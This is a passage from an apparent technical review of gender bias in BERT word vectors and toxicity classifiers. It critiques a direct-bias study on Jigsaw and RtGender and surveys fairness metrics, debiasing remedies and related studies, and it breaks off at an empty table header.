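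They also mistakenly compare accuracy with other measures when they report "dramatically higher accuracy" than Devlin and colleagues on CoLA (81.6 against 52.1) and QQP (90.8 against 71.2), and suggest that improvements to BERT since 2018 may be the reason. The 71.2 for QQP is an F1 score, and the corresponding accuracy was 89.2%, according to *SqueezeBERT* (2020). The 52.1 for CoLA is a Matthews correlation, which adjusts for one answer being more common than the other. The CoLA error is understandable because the caption in Devlin and colleagues' paper implies that the figure is an accuracy. Neither error affects the direct bias scores.

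The running time listed for QNLI seems too short. For most of the datasets, training took between 0.05 and 0.07 seconds per example. At that speed, 20 runs on QNLI would have taken about 100 hours, but the table lists 19 hours. The figure could be a misprint, or there could have been only about four runs. RtGender took more than twice as long per example as Jigsaw, possibly because the model processed longer stretches of text. If so, the two datasets differed in their training settings as well as in their content.

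### Why the accuracy figures are hard to interpret

The 95.3% accuracy on Jigsaw is hard to judge because Babaeianjelodar and colleagues don't report how many of their comments were toxic. A program that answered "not toxic" every time would score about 92% on a random sample of the 2019 dataset.

The sample probably wasn't an even mix of typical toxic and harmless comments. Nanda and colleagues' best BERT classifier, trained on more than 900,000 comments from the same dataset, had an AUC of about 0.949. If the scores of toxic and harmless comments follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations, that corresponds to about 88% accuracy on an evenly mixed sample. A model trained on 3,377 lines is unlikely to have reached 95.3% on such a sample. Probably either most of the comments were harmless or the sample left out borderline cases.

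If the 3,377-line sample was random, it had about 270 toxic comments. If it came only from comments with identity labels, about 420 lines would mention women, and fewer than 60 of those would be toxic. BERT may therefore have been fine-tuned on very little of the material that was supposed to make it more biased.

The 81% for RtGender is even harder to interpret because the balance between women and men depends on which of the five sources the lines came from. For example, always answering "man" for the comments to politicians in Field and Tsvetkov's test data would have beaten 81%. On a balanced sample, 81% would be remarkable, since Field and Tsvetkov's networks barely beat chance when working without names and gendered words.

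Babaeianjelodar and colleagues don't identify the RtGender sources they used. They give the size of the RtGender data as 49 megabytes, or about 4,900 bytes for each of the 10,000 lines. That is several hundred words per line, but replies to TED talks, the longest in the corpus, average only 82 words, so the 49 megabytes must include text that they didn't use for training. The whole corpus would be far larger than 49 megabytes, since its responses contain more than 560 million words by Voigt and colleagues' counts.

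They also don't report whether the same people appeared in both the training and test data, an overlap that Field and Tsvetkov avoided. If there was overlap, BERT might have reached 81% partly by recognising individual senators and actors.

### How fine-tuning changes BERT's layers

Fine-tuning mainly changes the top layers, the ones Babaeianjelodar and colleagues measured. Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) provide the best evidence for this in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, which studied the same version of BERT. They took 5,000 tokens, calculated the cosine between every pair in the original model and again in a fine-tuned one, and correlated the two sets of cosines. A correlation of 1 would mean that the tokens had kept the same relationships to each other.

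The layers nearest the input hardly changed. After training on MNLI, the correlation was still 0.84 in the second-to-last layer. Training BERT to answer questions about a passage changed the layers from about the eighth upwards, and training it to analyse sentence structure changed those from the fourth or fifth upwards.

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) found a similar pattern in the larger, 24-layer BERT. After fine-tuning the model on RTE, the researchers put the original layers back, starting from the top, and checked how well it predicted masked words in Wikipedia text. Putting back about ten layers was often enough to restore its original ability. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020) reports that training on MRPC also affected the top layers most.

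Any fine-tuning should therefore change direct bias somewhat, whatever the text is about. But that doesn't explain why the score rose all ten times. If fine-tuning moved the vectors at random, the score would be about as likely to fall as to rise, and the chance of ten rises out of ten would be 1 in 1,024.

One possible reason is that fine-tuning makes BERT's vectors simpler. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) divided the vectors into clusters that each contained examples with only one label. For a task with 50 question types, the smaller BERT's vectors needed 162 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 afterwards. If the vectors also end up spread over fewer dimensions, their cosines with any direction, including the gender direction, will tend to grow.

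The formula for the chance level gives random vectors a direct bias of 0.0509 in 246 dimensions and 0.0703, the average for the GLUE datasets, in 129. Roughly halving the effective number of dimensions could therefore produce the typical GLUE increase without adding any information about gender. This is only a possibility, since Zhou and Srikumar counted clusters, not dimensions, but it would explain why such different tasks all raised the score.

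WNLI provides some evidence that the direct bias score can rise without useful learning. BERT got 52% on this two-choice task, about the same as guessing, yet its direct bias rose by 0.0244, twice as much as after training on Jigsaw. The low accuracy is a known problem, and *Mask More and Mask Later* (2022) leaves WNLI out because standard fine-tuning can't beat always giving the most common answer.

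WNLI is an imperfect control because its sentences are about what pronouns refer to, so even unsuccessful training might have altered the vectors for "he" and "she". BERT could also have memorised the 636 training examples, which would change its vectors without improving its performance on new ones. Still, if training that fails at its task can add 0.0244, an increase of 0.0119 is weak evidence that toxic comments made BERT more biased.

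### Why RtGender had such a large effect

RtGender's score is too high to dismiss in the same way, but it may reflect BERT learning its task rather than absorbing prejudice from the comments. A model that has to predict whether someone is a woman or a man benefits from vectors that separate female from male words. Zhou and Srikumar found that examples with different labels moved further apart during fine-tuning, and in RtGender the labels are the two genders.

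Zhou and Srikumar's finding doesn't fit RtGender exactly, because they measured the distances on tasks that label individual words, such as identifying parts of speech. For RtGender, BERT bases its prediction on the special marker at the start of the text, so the separation would have to spread from there to the word vectors through the layers below. That is plausible, because the marker gets its information from the words, but they didn't test it.

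Suppose fine-tuning stretched every word's vector by a factor of 2.5 along the gender direction and changed nothing else. Each profession's cosine would grow by about the same factor, so the average would rise from 0.0509 to about 0.127, almost exactly the RtGender score. The order of the professions from most female to most male would stay the same. In that case, fine-tuning on the comments would only have amplified the stereotypes BERT already had.

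Amplification can still matter if someone reuses the model for another purpose, because "nurse" and "engineer" would carry stronger hints about gender than before. But the cause would be the decision to train a gender predictor rather than prejudice in the comments. Babaeianjelodar and colleagues could have tested whether the comments added stereotypes of their own by comparing the professions' signed cosines before and after training.

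The gendered words in the profession list, such as "actress" and "waitress", can't account for the whole increase. An average rise of 0.0762 over 320 words adds up to 24.4. The list has at least 24 gendered words, and since no absolute cosine can exceed 1, 24 words could contribute at most 24 to that total. Many neutral words must have shifted too, unless the list contains considerably more than 24 gendered words.

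Something similar may have happened with CoLA. Its sentences come from books and articles on linguistics, where standard examples feature people called John and Mary. To recognise that "John hurt herself" is ungrammatical, a model needs to know which names and pronouns go together. Mary and John, and herself and himself, are two of the ten pairs that define the gender direction. Fine-tuning on CoLA may therefore have strengthened gender in BERT's vectors because the model needs that information to judge grammar. If so, the second-highest score in the experiment would be a sign of competence as well.

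### Why Jigsaw had such a small effect

Babaeianjelodar and colleagues' explanation was that most of the toxic comments concerned race or sexuality. This probably describes the comments accurately, and it fits what Sahoo and colleagues found when they relabelled attacks from the 2019 dataset. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) compared classifiers, including several derived from BERT, and found that they performed worst on comments that mention Black, white, Muslim or homosexual people.

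This doesn't fully explain the result, though, because fine-tuning doesn't teach BERT to imitate the comments. If BERT had to predict masked words, as in pre-training, then masking "she" in the invented comment "Typical nurse, she never listens" would teach it to link nurses with women. But in fine-tuning it only has to predict whether the comment is toxic, so the link between "nurse" and "she" will grow stronger only if that helps with the prediction.

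So the number of comments about women probably matters less than whether the toxicity label depends on gender. Comments that mention men are toxic only slightly more often than comments that mention women, and the counts in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Model Bias* (2019) put the difference even lower, at about half a percentage point. Distinguishing women from men would therefore help a classifier little in predicting toxicity.

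Fine-tuning BERT only on Jigsaw comments that mention women or men would help decide between these two explanations. The score should rise well above 0.0628 if Jigsaw's effect was small because few toxic comments concerned gender, but stay low if the effect was small because toxicity is about equally common for both genders. The second explanation seems more likely, because it also accounts for the result on RtGender, where the label is gender itself.

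The small increase could come entirely from the gendered professions, with no increase in the neutral ones. An average rise of 0.0119 over 320 words adds up to 3.8, and an average rise of 0.16 in 24 words like "actress" and "policeman" would be enough to produce that total.

The effect could also be larger in BERT's normal use than the score suggests. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's vectors much more for text like the fine-tuning data than for Wikipedia sentences. If Babaeianjelodar and colleagues measured the profession words on their own or in neutral sentences, they could have missed changes that appear only in text such as angry comments. The same applies to RtGender, so the difference between the two datasets could be larger or smaller on real comments.

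A direct bias score after fine-tuning therefore depends on the labels as well as the text. The same RtGender replies might produce a much lower score if BERT were fine-tuned to predict their sentiment. So Chen and colleagues went too far when they later wrote that the 2020 results had confirmed the score as a way of measuring gender bias in an unknown corpus.

Continuing BERT's masked-word training on abusive text, without any labels, would better test whether such text makes the model more biased. HateBERT, one of the models in Duchêne and colleagues' comparison, is a BERT model that was trained further in this way on about 1.5 million Reddit messages that contain abuse. Comparing its direct bias with that of a BERT given the same amount of extra training on polite Reddit messages would separate the effect of the abuse from the effect of Reddit text in general.

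### The missing controls

Shuffling the labels would be the most useful addition. If Babaeianjelodar and colleagues had randomly reassigned the genders in RtGender before training, BERT would have trained on the same replies for the same number of steps, but it could not have learned anything about gender from the labels. A score that still reached about 0.12 would suggest that the text or the training process caused the increase. A score of about 0.07, like the GLUE average, would show that the gender labels caused most of it. The same control for Jigsaw would show whether learning to recognise toxicity contributed to its increase. Based on their running times, 20 runs with shuffled labels would have taken about a day for RtGender and less than four hours for Jigsaw.

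Swapping the tasks would also help. About 15,000 RtGender pairs have sentiment labels, so researchers could train one model to predict gender and another to predict sentiment from the same replies. For Jigsaw, they could train a model to predict whether a comment mentions a woman or a man. If both gender tasks produced high scores and the other two tasks low ones, the choice of corpus would matter much less than the paper's title, *Quantifying Gender Bias in Different Corpora*, implies.

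The datasets should also be the same size. RtGender had three times as many lines as Jigsaw, and the number of training steps affects how consistent the results are. Mosbach and colleagues cut three GLUE datasets to 1,000 examples each and fine-tuned the larger BERT 25 times on each. With the usual three epochs, the results varied more and many more runs failed. When they trained for as many steps as on the full data, the variation returned almost to normal. Babaeianjelodar and colleagues noticed that their scores varied less for larger datasets, but they always used three epochs, so they couldn't tell whether the extra data or the extra steps caused this.

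The researchers had 20 runs for each dataset but don't publish how much the scores varied between runs. They describe RtGender's score as "significantly higher" than the base model's without reporting a statistical test. If the published scores are averages over the 20 runs, chance differences between runs are probably not a serious problem. Jigsaw's increase would be more than twice its standard error as long as the standard deviation between runs was below about 0.027, and 0.027 is more than half the base score.

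The choice of comments is a bigger source of uncertainty. All 20 Jigsaw runs apparently used the same 3,377 comments, so they can't show whether a different set would have given the same result. Drawing a new sample for each run would have measured both kinds of variation at once. The choice of sample matters more for Jigsaw than for RtGender, whose score is so far from the rest that a different sample probably wouldn't bring it down to the GLUE average.

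Babaeianjelodar and colleagues also didn't compare the classifiers' decisions by gender. They report one accuracy figure for each dataset, covering all its test examples. The overall accuracy of 95.3% on Jigsaw doesn't show whether the BERT model trained on that dataset flagged harmless comments about women more often than harmless comments about men.

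## How toxicity classifiers treat comments that mention women and men

When researchers measure toxicity classifiers' decisions instead of word vectors, they find only a small gap between comments that mention women and comments that mention men. In the most direct test of BERT fine-tuned on Jigsaw comments, the share of harmless comments flagged as toxic differed by about one percentage point, and which group was flagged more often depended on the method of measurement. The gaps are much larger for words like "gay" and for classifiers trained specifically to detect sexism.

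### How to measure a gap in decisions

A classifier's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless comments that it flags as toxic. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic comments that it flags. Each rate gives a gap:

false positive gap = FPR(comments about women) − FPR(comments about men)

true positive gap = TPR(comments about women) − TPR(comments about men)

Suppose a classifier flags 60 of 1,000 harmless comments about women and 50 of 1,000 about men. The false positive gap is then one percentage point, and a site that deletes flagged comments will wrongly delete a slightly larger share of the harmless comments about women. If the true positive gap is negative, a larger share of the toxic comments about women than about men will stay online.

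Studies with many groups often measure how far each group's rate is from the overall rate and add up the differences, as Dixon and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier can get a perfect score of zero on this total by giving every comment the same label, so the gaps mean little without a measure of accuracy.

The error rates also depend on the threshold for flagging a comment, so Borkan and colleagues proposed three measures that don't use one. Each is an AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. The measures differ in whether the toxic and harmless comments come from those that mention the group or from the "background", which is all the comments that don't.

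| Measure (for women) | Harmless comments | Toxic comments | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About women | About women | The classifier can't tell toxic from harmless in comments about women |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | About women | Background | Harmless comments about women look toxic |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Background | About women | Toxic comments about women look harmless |

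BPSN measures how often a classifier scores toxic background comments above harmless comments about a group, such as women. For example, if two harmless comments about women score 0.2 and 0.6, and two toxic background comments score 0.5 and 0.9, they form four pairs of one harmless and one toxic comment. The toxic comment scores higher in three of the four pairs, so BPSN is 0.75. In the remaining pair, the harmless comment scores 0.6 and the toxic one 0.5, so any threshold that catches the toxic comment also flags the harmless one.

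A low BPSN for women doesn't by itself show a gender gap, because it compares comments about women with background comments, not with comments about men. If BPSN were 0.75 for both genders, the classifier would be equally likely to score a non-toxic comment about either gender above a toxic background comment.

The AUC measures also miss shifts that are too small to put comments in the wrong order. Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap for this purpose. For harmless comments about women, it is

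AEG = ½ − P(a harmless background comment scores higher than a harmless comment about women)

It is 0 when neither set tends to score higher, 0.5 when the comments about women always score higher, and −0.5 when they always score lower.

All of these measures compare different comments, and comments about women may differ from comments about men in topic or tone. A counterfactual test keeps the rest of the comment fixed:

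swap gap = average of [f(comment with female words) − f(comment with male words)]

Here f is 1 if the classifier flags the comment and 0 if it doesn't. A positive gap means female words make a flag more likely.

### Perspective's classifiers

Borkan and colleagues tested the first version of Perspective's classifier and a later version whose training data Jigsaw had rebalanced using the method of Dixon and colleagues. They reused the template sentences from Dixon's study. The table gives BPSN and the average equality gap for harmless sentences.

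| Term | BPSN, first version | BPSN, later version | AEG, first version | AEG, later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.11 | −0.25 |
| Female | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| Nonbinary | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.06 | −0.31 |
| Transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

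Both versions ranked toxic sentences above harmless ones almost perfectly when the sentences contained "male" or "female". With "homosexual", the first version did worse than guessing, giving a harmless sentence containing that word a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence about another group 57% of the time. Rebalancing the data fixed most of this, but the average equality gap barely changed, so harmless sentences about gay people still tended to score higher than other harmless sentences.

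The gap also differs slightly between women and men. In the later version, a harmless sentence with "male" scored lower than a harmless background sentence 75% of the time, compared with 63% for one with "female". The first version had a similar difference. The word "female" therefore seems to have counted as slightly more toxic than "male", though never by enough to put a harmless sentence above a toxic one.

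Templates are easy to classify because they are written to be obviously toxic or obviously harmless. Borkan and colleagues also tested both versions on real comments from the 2019 dataset, and the scores were lower and varied more between groups. The classifiers were most biased towards toxicity for comments that mention Black, homosexual or Jewish people, and least biased for comments that mention men, Christians or Asian people; comments that mention women were in neither group. The later version was clearly better on comments of under 100 characters, which Jigsaw had focused on when it rebalanced the data, but the two versions differed much less over comments of all lengths.

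### BERT trained on Jigsaw comments

Chen, Ji and Evans (2024) provide the best evidence about BERT in *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models*, which compares the two ways of measuring a gender gap. They fine-tuned the smaller BERT on 42,523 comments from the 2019 dataset and tested it on another 5,448. They kept only comments that annotators had clearly marked as mentioning women more than men or the reverse. For the swap test, a program replaced gendered words with their counterparts. They trained each version of the classifier five times.

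The results are differences in percentage points, with the figure for men subtracted from the figure for women. Chen and colleagues' figures for harmless comments measure correct decisions, not mistakes, so the false positive gaps here are those figures with the sign reversed.

| Training (Chen and colleagues, BERT) | False positive gap, groups | False positive gap, swap | All flags, groups | All flags, swap |
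|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | −1.28 | +0.73 | −2.79 | +0.89 |
| With gender-swapped copies | −1.52 | +0.24 | −3.02 | +0.25 |
| Reweighted | −0.39 | +1.05 | −1.44 | +1.44 |
| Reweighted, with swapped copies | −0.62 | +0.24 | −1.76 | +0.33 |

After normal training, BERT wrongly flagged comments about men as toxic more often than comments about women. Yet when the researchers changed only the gendered words in a comment, BERT was more likely to flag the female version. ALBERT, a related model, showed both patterns. Similarly, Perspective gave template sentences slightly higher toxicity scores with "female" than with "male".

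Both results can be true because comments that mention men may contain more insults, arguments or politics, which would raise their scores regardless of how BERT treats the word "he". Swapping the gendered words removes that difference, so any remaining gap comes from the words themselves. Chen and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they split the comments by how strongly annotators agreed on the gender mentioned. The gap between comments about men and comments about women varied across these sets, while the gap produced by swapping words stayed about the same.

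The reason female words raise the score is less obvious, given that comments about men are toxic slightly more often. Some words for women may appear in insults more often than their male counterparts, or BERT may have learned the association before fine-tuning. Swapping the gendered words could also affect the score by making a comment read oddly, as when a well-known male politician becomes "she".

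A perfect classifier would have no gap in false positives, but its gap in all flags would be about −2.1 percentage points, because comments about women were less often toxic than those about men. In the training data, the rates were 10.0% and 12.1%, and the test data were similar. With normal training, the gap in all flags is 0.7 points further from zero than −2.1. With reweighting, it is −1.44, which is closer to zero but about as far from −2.1.

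These gaps are also uncertain. The true positive gap was −2.77 by groups and +2.33 by swapping, with standard deviations of 0.67 and 1.06 between training runs. But all five runs used the same test comments, and only about 590 of those were toxic, so the group figure could easily be off by four points in either direction because of which comments were in the test set. The figures for harmless comments are steadier, and swapping is less affected because it compares each comment with a swapped version of itself.

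### Why a remedy can help one measure and hurt the other

Training on gender-swapped copies cut the swap gap in false positives by two-thirds but left the group gap slightly wider. Reweighting did the opposite.

When the training data includes gender-swapped copies of comments, gendered words no longer help BERT predict toxicity. But the comments that originally mentioned men keep their topics and tone, which BERT can still use.

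Reweighting makes some training comments count more, so that gender and toxicity are unrelated in the weighted data. Under the standard formula, toxic comments about women get a weight of 1.08 here and those about men get 0.90. BERT can fit these weights most easily by raising its scores for female words. This offsets the higher scores that comments about men get for other reasons, so the group gap shrinks. But the swap gap grows, because BERT already scored female words slightly too high.

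Combining the remedies reduced both gaps. None of the remedies reduced accuracy, and all the BERT versions had AUCs between 0.924 and 0.932. Gender swapping had looked very successful in tests by Park and colleagues, but those tests used pairs of sentences that differed only in a gendered word, which is what the training had prepared the classifier for.

Chen and colleagues also showed that a classifier can pass a swap test and still treat the groups differently. They trained a simple word-counting model to guess people's occupations from online biographies, then set the weight of every explicitly gendered word to zero. This necessarily removed the swap gap, but for most occupations the model still recognised women and men at different rates. It was using other words that are more common in one gender's biographies, and a swap test can't detect bias from words it doesn't swap.

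### Two studies that say less about gender than they seem to

Zhang and colleagues tried another form of reweighting on the 2019 Jigsaw data, using an LSTM (a recurrent network, older than BERT). Each comment's weight is

w = P(label) / P(label, given the identities mentioned)

so a toxic comment counts for less if the group it mentions appears in many toxic comments. They also took the length of the comment into account. They tested the classifier on template sentences with 50 identity terms, and the sum of the false positive gaps fell from 3.088 to 0.085. That is an average of about 6 percentage points per term before and 0.2 afterwards. Part of the drop came from a general improvement, since the overall false positive rate on the templates fell from 3.5% to 0.1%. The AUC on ordinary comments fell from 0.928 to 0.922.

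The total combines all 50 terms, the worst of which were "gay", "homosexual" and "lesbian", so it can't show what happened to the difference between women and men. The method would hardly affect that difference. If length is ignored, the toxicity rates in the 2019 dataset give toxic comments a weight of 0.28 when they mention homosexual people, 0.58 for women and 0.53 for men.

Zhang and colleagues measured a gap between women and men on tweets labelled for sexism, using a version of the data that Park and colleagues had used. Without a remedy, the false positive gap was 14.7 points, more than ten times as large as the gaps in BERT trained on Jigsaw. Gender swapping reduced it to 4.7 points and reweighting to 5.7. The AUC on the template sentences stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 with or without a remedy, so these classifiers were poor at the task. The comparison with Jigsaw involves different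 models and test sentences, but it agrees with the earlier evidence that data collected to capture sexism produce much wider gaps than data on general abuse.

Bui and von der Wense tested whether models trained with adapters are less fair than fully fine-tuned ones. Adapters are small modules that developers add to a model and train while its original weights stay frozen, which takes about 30% less time. The researchers compared comments that mention a group with comments that don't, and reported the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates. For gender, a category that also included sexuality, the gap was 8.12 points for fully fine-tuned BERT, 7.62 with adapters and 8.99 with LoRA, a similar technique. With full fine-tuning, the gap was 9.30 points for race and 19.38 for religion.

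The 8.12 is hard to interpret because it combines gender with sexuality. More fundamentally, it compares comments that mention either topic with comments that mention neither, so it could be large even if BERT treated women and men identically. Bui and von der Wense acknowledge that separating female from male would require a more detailed analysis. They also tested HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts for which their "gender" group includes only women and men, but those results still don't compare the two. BERT's figure there was 6.79, and it fell to 5.79 with adapters and 4.42 with LoRA.

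### Names

Comments often mention people by name, and the name can also affect the toxicity score. Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) of Google tested this in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, using comments from RtGender. They picked 1,000 comments from each of four RtGender sources (both Facebook collections, Reddit and Fitocracy). Each comment had at most 50 words and contained a pronoun such as "he" or "her", with female and male pronouns equally common. They then replaced the pronoun with the names of controversial public figures and ran a toxicity classifier on every version.

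When different names replaced the pronoun in a comment, the highest and lowest toxicity scores were more than 0.10 apart on average. Some names raised the score by an average of over 0.03 compared with the pronoun, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90, while the same sentence scored 0.80 with Katy Perry's name, 0.74 with Taylor Swift's and 0.69 with Rihanna's.

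These shifts can change whether the classifier flags a comment. Of the comments it flagged in at least one version, with the pronoun or with the name, 10% to 40% were flagged in only one, depending on the threshold. Names made the most difference in low-scoring comments, which contain few other signs of toxicity.

The results from Prabhakaran and colleagues are good evidence that a classifier can learn associations with particular people, but weak evidence of a gender gap, because they plotted women's and men's names separately without reporting an average difference. They found that politicians and actors had higher scores than musicians and athletes. A comparison of female and male names would need to match people by profession and by how much abuse they attract, or use ordinary first names.

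### Harmless sentences about women

The problem is harder for misogyny detectors because nearly every example of abuse in their training data mentions women. Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019) studied the consequences in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, using 4,000 training tweets, 45% of them misogynous. They warn that a classifier trained on such data can give a high misogyny score to a neutral sentence such as "You are a woman".

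They built 1,464 template sentences from synonyms for "woman", half misogynous and half not. Their classifier, a small network on top of ready-made sentence vectors, had an AUC of 0.717 on real tweets and 0.634 on the templates. The sum of the false positive gaps between the synonyms was 17.49. (Like the totals of Dixon and colleagues, this presumably covers all ten training runs. With twelve synonyms, the average gap would be about 15 percentage points.)

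As a remedy, they added tweets from another collection, chosen so that each synonym appeared in misogynous and harmless tweets in the usual proportion. When they also matched the tweets by length, the total fell to 8.80. But adding the same number of random tweets lowered it to 12.18, so more than half of the improvement may have come from having more data. Random text had not helped in the earlier experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

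Every term in the templates means "woman", so the test can measure whether a classifier treats "girl" and "lady" the same, but not whether it treats sentences about women worse than sentences about men. It is also hard to write a template that is clearly harmless. Nozza and colleagues count "women should be protected" as not misogynous, but it comes close to the textbook description of benevolent sexism.

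BERT has similar trouble with these templates. In *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022), BERT fine-tuned on the same tweets had an average BPSN of 0.67. Its subgroup AUC was only 0.71, so much of the problem was that it couldn't reliably separate misogynous from harmless sentences even when both used the same word for women.

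Their remedy changes how BERT's attention layers behave during fine-tuning. For each word, attention sets how much each word in the sentence contributes to its new vector. In one of their examples, BERT wrongly flagged a friendly sentence because of the word "girl", whose new vector came almost entirely from itself. The remedy penalizes attention that is concentrated on few words, so that BERT uses more of the sentence. BPSN rose to 0.75 and results on real tweets improved slightly, without needing a list of words to protect. The method did little for Italian, where BERT did well on real tweets but had a BPSN of 0.48 on the templates, about the same as guessing. The remedy raised that score by only one point.

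### Non-binary people

There is much less evidence about comments that mention non-binary people. Chen and colleagues used only female and male labels, and Prabhakaran and colleagues left other genders to future work. The 2019 dataset has labels for "transgender" and "other gender", but about 20 times as many of its comments mention women as mention transgender people.

On the test sentences that Borkan and colleagues built from templates, both versions of Perspective scored toxic sentences containing "nonbinary" above harmless ones, and the harmless ones scored lower than most other harmless sentences. The word was probably too rare in the training comments to have become associated with abuse. By contrast, harmless sentences containing "transgender" scored higher than a harmless background sentence 91% of the time in the first version and 82% in the later one.

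A swap test for non-binary people is harder to design than one for women and men. Replacing "he is" with "they are" changes the grammar and may make the sentence seem to be about several people. If the score changes, any of these differences could be the cause. Sentences written separately for each pronoun and checked by people who use it would be a fairer test.

### Errors by the author's gender

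A classifier might also make mistakes at different rates on comments written by women and comments written by men. Nobody can check this with the Jigsaw data alone, because the 2019 dataset doesn't identify who wrote the comments. Swapping gendered words doesn't help either, because people also reveal their gender through style and topic, not only through words like "she".

Research shows that emotion classifiers make such errors. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun et al., 2026) used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where people share how they feel. Users had stated their gender and tagged each post with their mood, so the researchers could compare a classifier's output with the writer's reported mood.

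The classifiers made more mistakes on men's posts than on women's. They confused positive and negative posts significantly more often for men in all 18 combinations of model and sentiment. The error rate was also significantly higher for men in 43 of 45 combinations of model and emotion, and it was never significantly higher for women. Nine language models with 8 to 30 billion parameters showed the same pattern, although Smirnov and colleagues treat this analysis as exploratory because they had not planned it in advance.

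A difference like this can distort research. If a classifier misses 30% of women's sad posts and 35% of men's, a group of women will look about 8% sadder than an equally sad group of men. Smirnov and colleagues estimate that gender alone could create a difference of more than 10% in nearly half of the combinations they tested.

Human annotators made the same mistake in a separate set of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events, choosing the wrong emotion 27.8% of the time for male authors and 23.6% for female authors. Part of the classifiers' bias could therefore come from their training labels. In toxicity datasets, the annotators' labels serve as the correct answers, so if annotators misread one gender's jokes as insults, a classifier that copied them would appear to make no mistake.

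Detecting emotion and detecting toxicity are different tasks, so these results can't show which gender a toxicity classifier would treat worse. RtGender could help answer that question because it includes the commenter's gender for Fitocracy replies. Researchers could have a sample of those replies labelled for toxicity and compare a classifier's errors on women's and men's comments.

### Newer models

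Large language models can also moderate comments without fine-tuning on Jigsaw. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) examined which topics these models associate with toxicity when they wrongly flag harmless text. Politics had the strongest association, and more advanced models such as GPT-4 Turbo had stronger stereotypes than weaker models. Oversensitivity to politics could indirectly produce a gender gap. If comments about men are more often about politicians, an oversensitive model will wrongly flag more of them, even if the word "he" doesn't affect its decisions.

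*Unequal Verdicts* (2026) tested six language models on a different task, deciding whether a statement is true, and varied only the speaker's stated gender. GPT-4.1 Mini, the most consistent of the six, correctly rejected one false statement when the speaker was "a judge" or "a female judge" but accepted it from "a male judge". Phi-4 changed its verdict on about 14% of statements when the gender changed. Five models showed a significant bias in one direction. The largest effects were in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, which called statements false more often when the speaker was a man, but even these were small (0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations). Other models showed a negligible bias against women.

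The evidence on large language models is too indirect to show whether the gap persists in them. It comes from other tasks or from comparisons between topics, and most of the models tested are small or dated. A more direct test would be to give a current model the female and male versions of the Jigsaw comments that Chen and colleagues used, and count how often its classification changes.

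## Whether gendered word vectors predict classifier behaviour

Classifiers with more gendered word vectors don't reliably make more biased decisions, at least when detecting abuse. Classifiers can use the gender information in BERT's vectors, and experiments on emotion prediction show that some do. But the size of a classifier's gender gap depends heavily on its training data, and measuring how gendered its vectors are is a poor way to predict it.

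### The argument in three steps

The concern behind the 2020 experiment on Jigsaw and RtGender comes down to three claims:

1. Fine-tuning changes how strongly BERT's vectors link words with gender.
2. The finished classifier uses those links in its decisions.
3. A model with a higher intrinsic score therefore makes more biased decisions.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning changes the vectors. Direct bias rose on all ten datasets in the 2020 experiments, most of all on RtGender. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found a similar effect in RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pre-training. After they trained it to predict people's occupations from online biographies, how strongly it linked an occupation with "she" depended on the share of that occupation's training biographies that were about women, and not detectably on the link before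 fine-tuning. When they repeated the analysis for a toxicity classifier, using negative associations with identity terms, the analysis explained only about 2% of the variation. That fits the small effect of Jigsaw in the 2020 experiments.

Whether a classifier uses gender is a separate matter. In BERT's usual design, the toxicity score before the softmax function is

score = w · h

Here h is BERT's vector for the marker at the start of the comment, and w is the list of weights for "toxic" minus the list for "not toxic". Suppose that changing "he" to "she" moves h a distance d along a gender direction g and does nothing else. The score then changes by

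change = d × (w · g)

A hypothetical model with d = 2 and w · g = 0.05 would have a change of 0.1, while one with d = 0.5 and w · g = 0.4 would have a change of 0.2. The first model encodes gender four times as strongly as the second but is half as biased.

Direct bias is at best a rough guide to d. The size of w · g depends on whether gender helped the model predict the labels during fine-tuning. Gender helps very little with the Jigsaw labels. In RtGender, gender is the label, so w · g has to be large. But a model trained to predict gender isn't biased just because it uses gender.

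The RtGender model's high score would matter more if someone fine-tuned the model again for another purpose, such as screening job applications. The concern would then be bias transfer, which usually refers to bias carried over from pre-training but could also happen between rounds of fine-tuning.

### Evidence that gender in the vectors matters

*Investigating Gender Bias in BERT* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria, 2021) provides the clearest sign that classifiers use gender in BERT's vectors. The researchers froze BERT and trained five small neural networks on its vector for the marker. Four rated how much joy, fear, sadness or anger a tweet expressed, and the fifth rated how positive it was. The researchers then compared the networks' ratings for female and male versions of sentences such as "Alan feels angry".

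To remove gender from BERT, the researchers wrote two versions of a text that differed only in 11 gendered words. At BERT's lowest layer, they subtracted the vectors in one version from those in the other and used principal component analysis to find the main direction of the differences. They removed every vector's component along that direction, passed the results to the next layer, and repeated the process at each layer up to the top. The table shows in how many of the 385 pairs each emotion network gave the female or the male version a higher score.

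| Network (Bhardwaj and colleagues, final layer) | Female higher, before | Male higher, before | Female higher, after | Male higher, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
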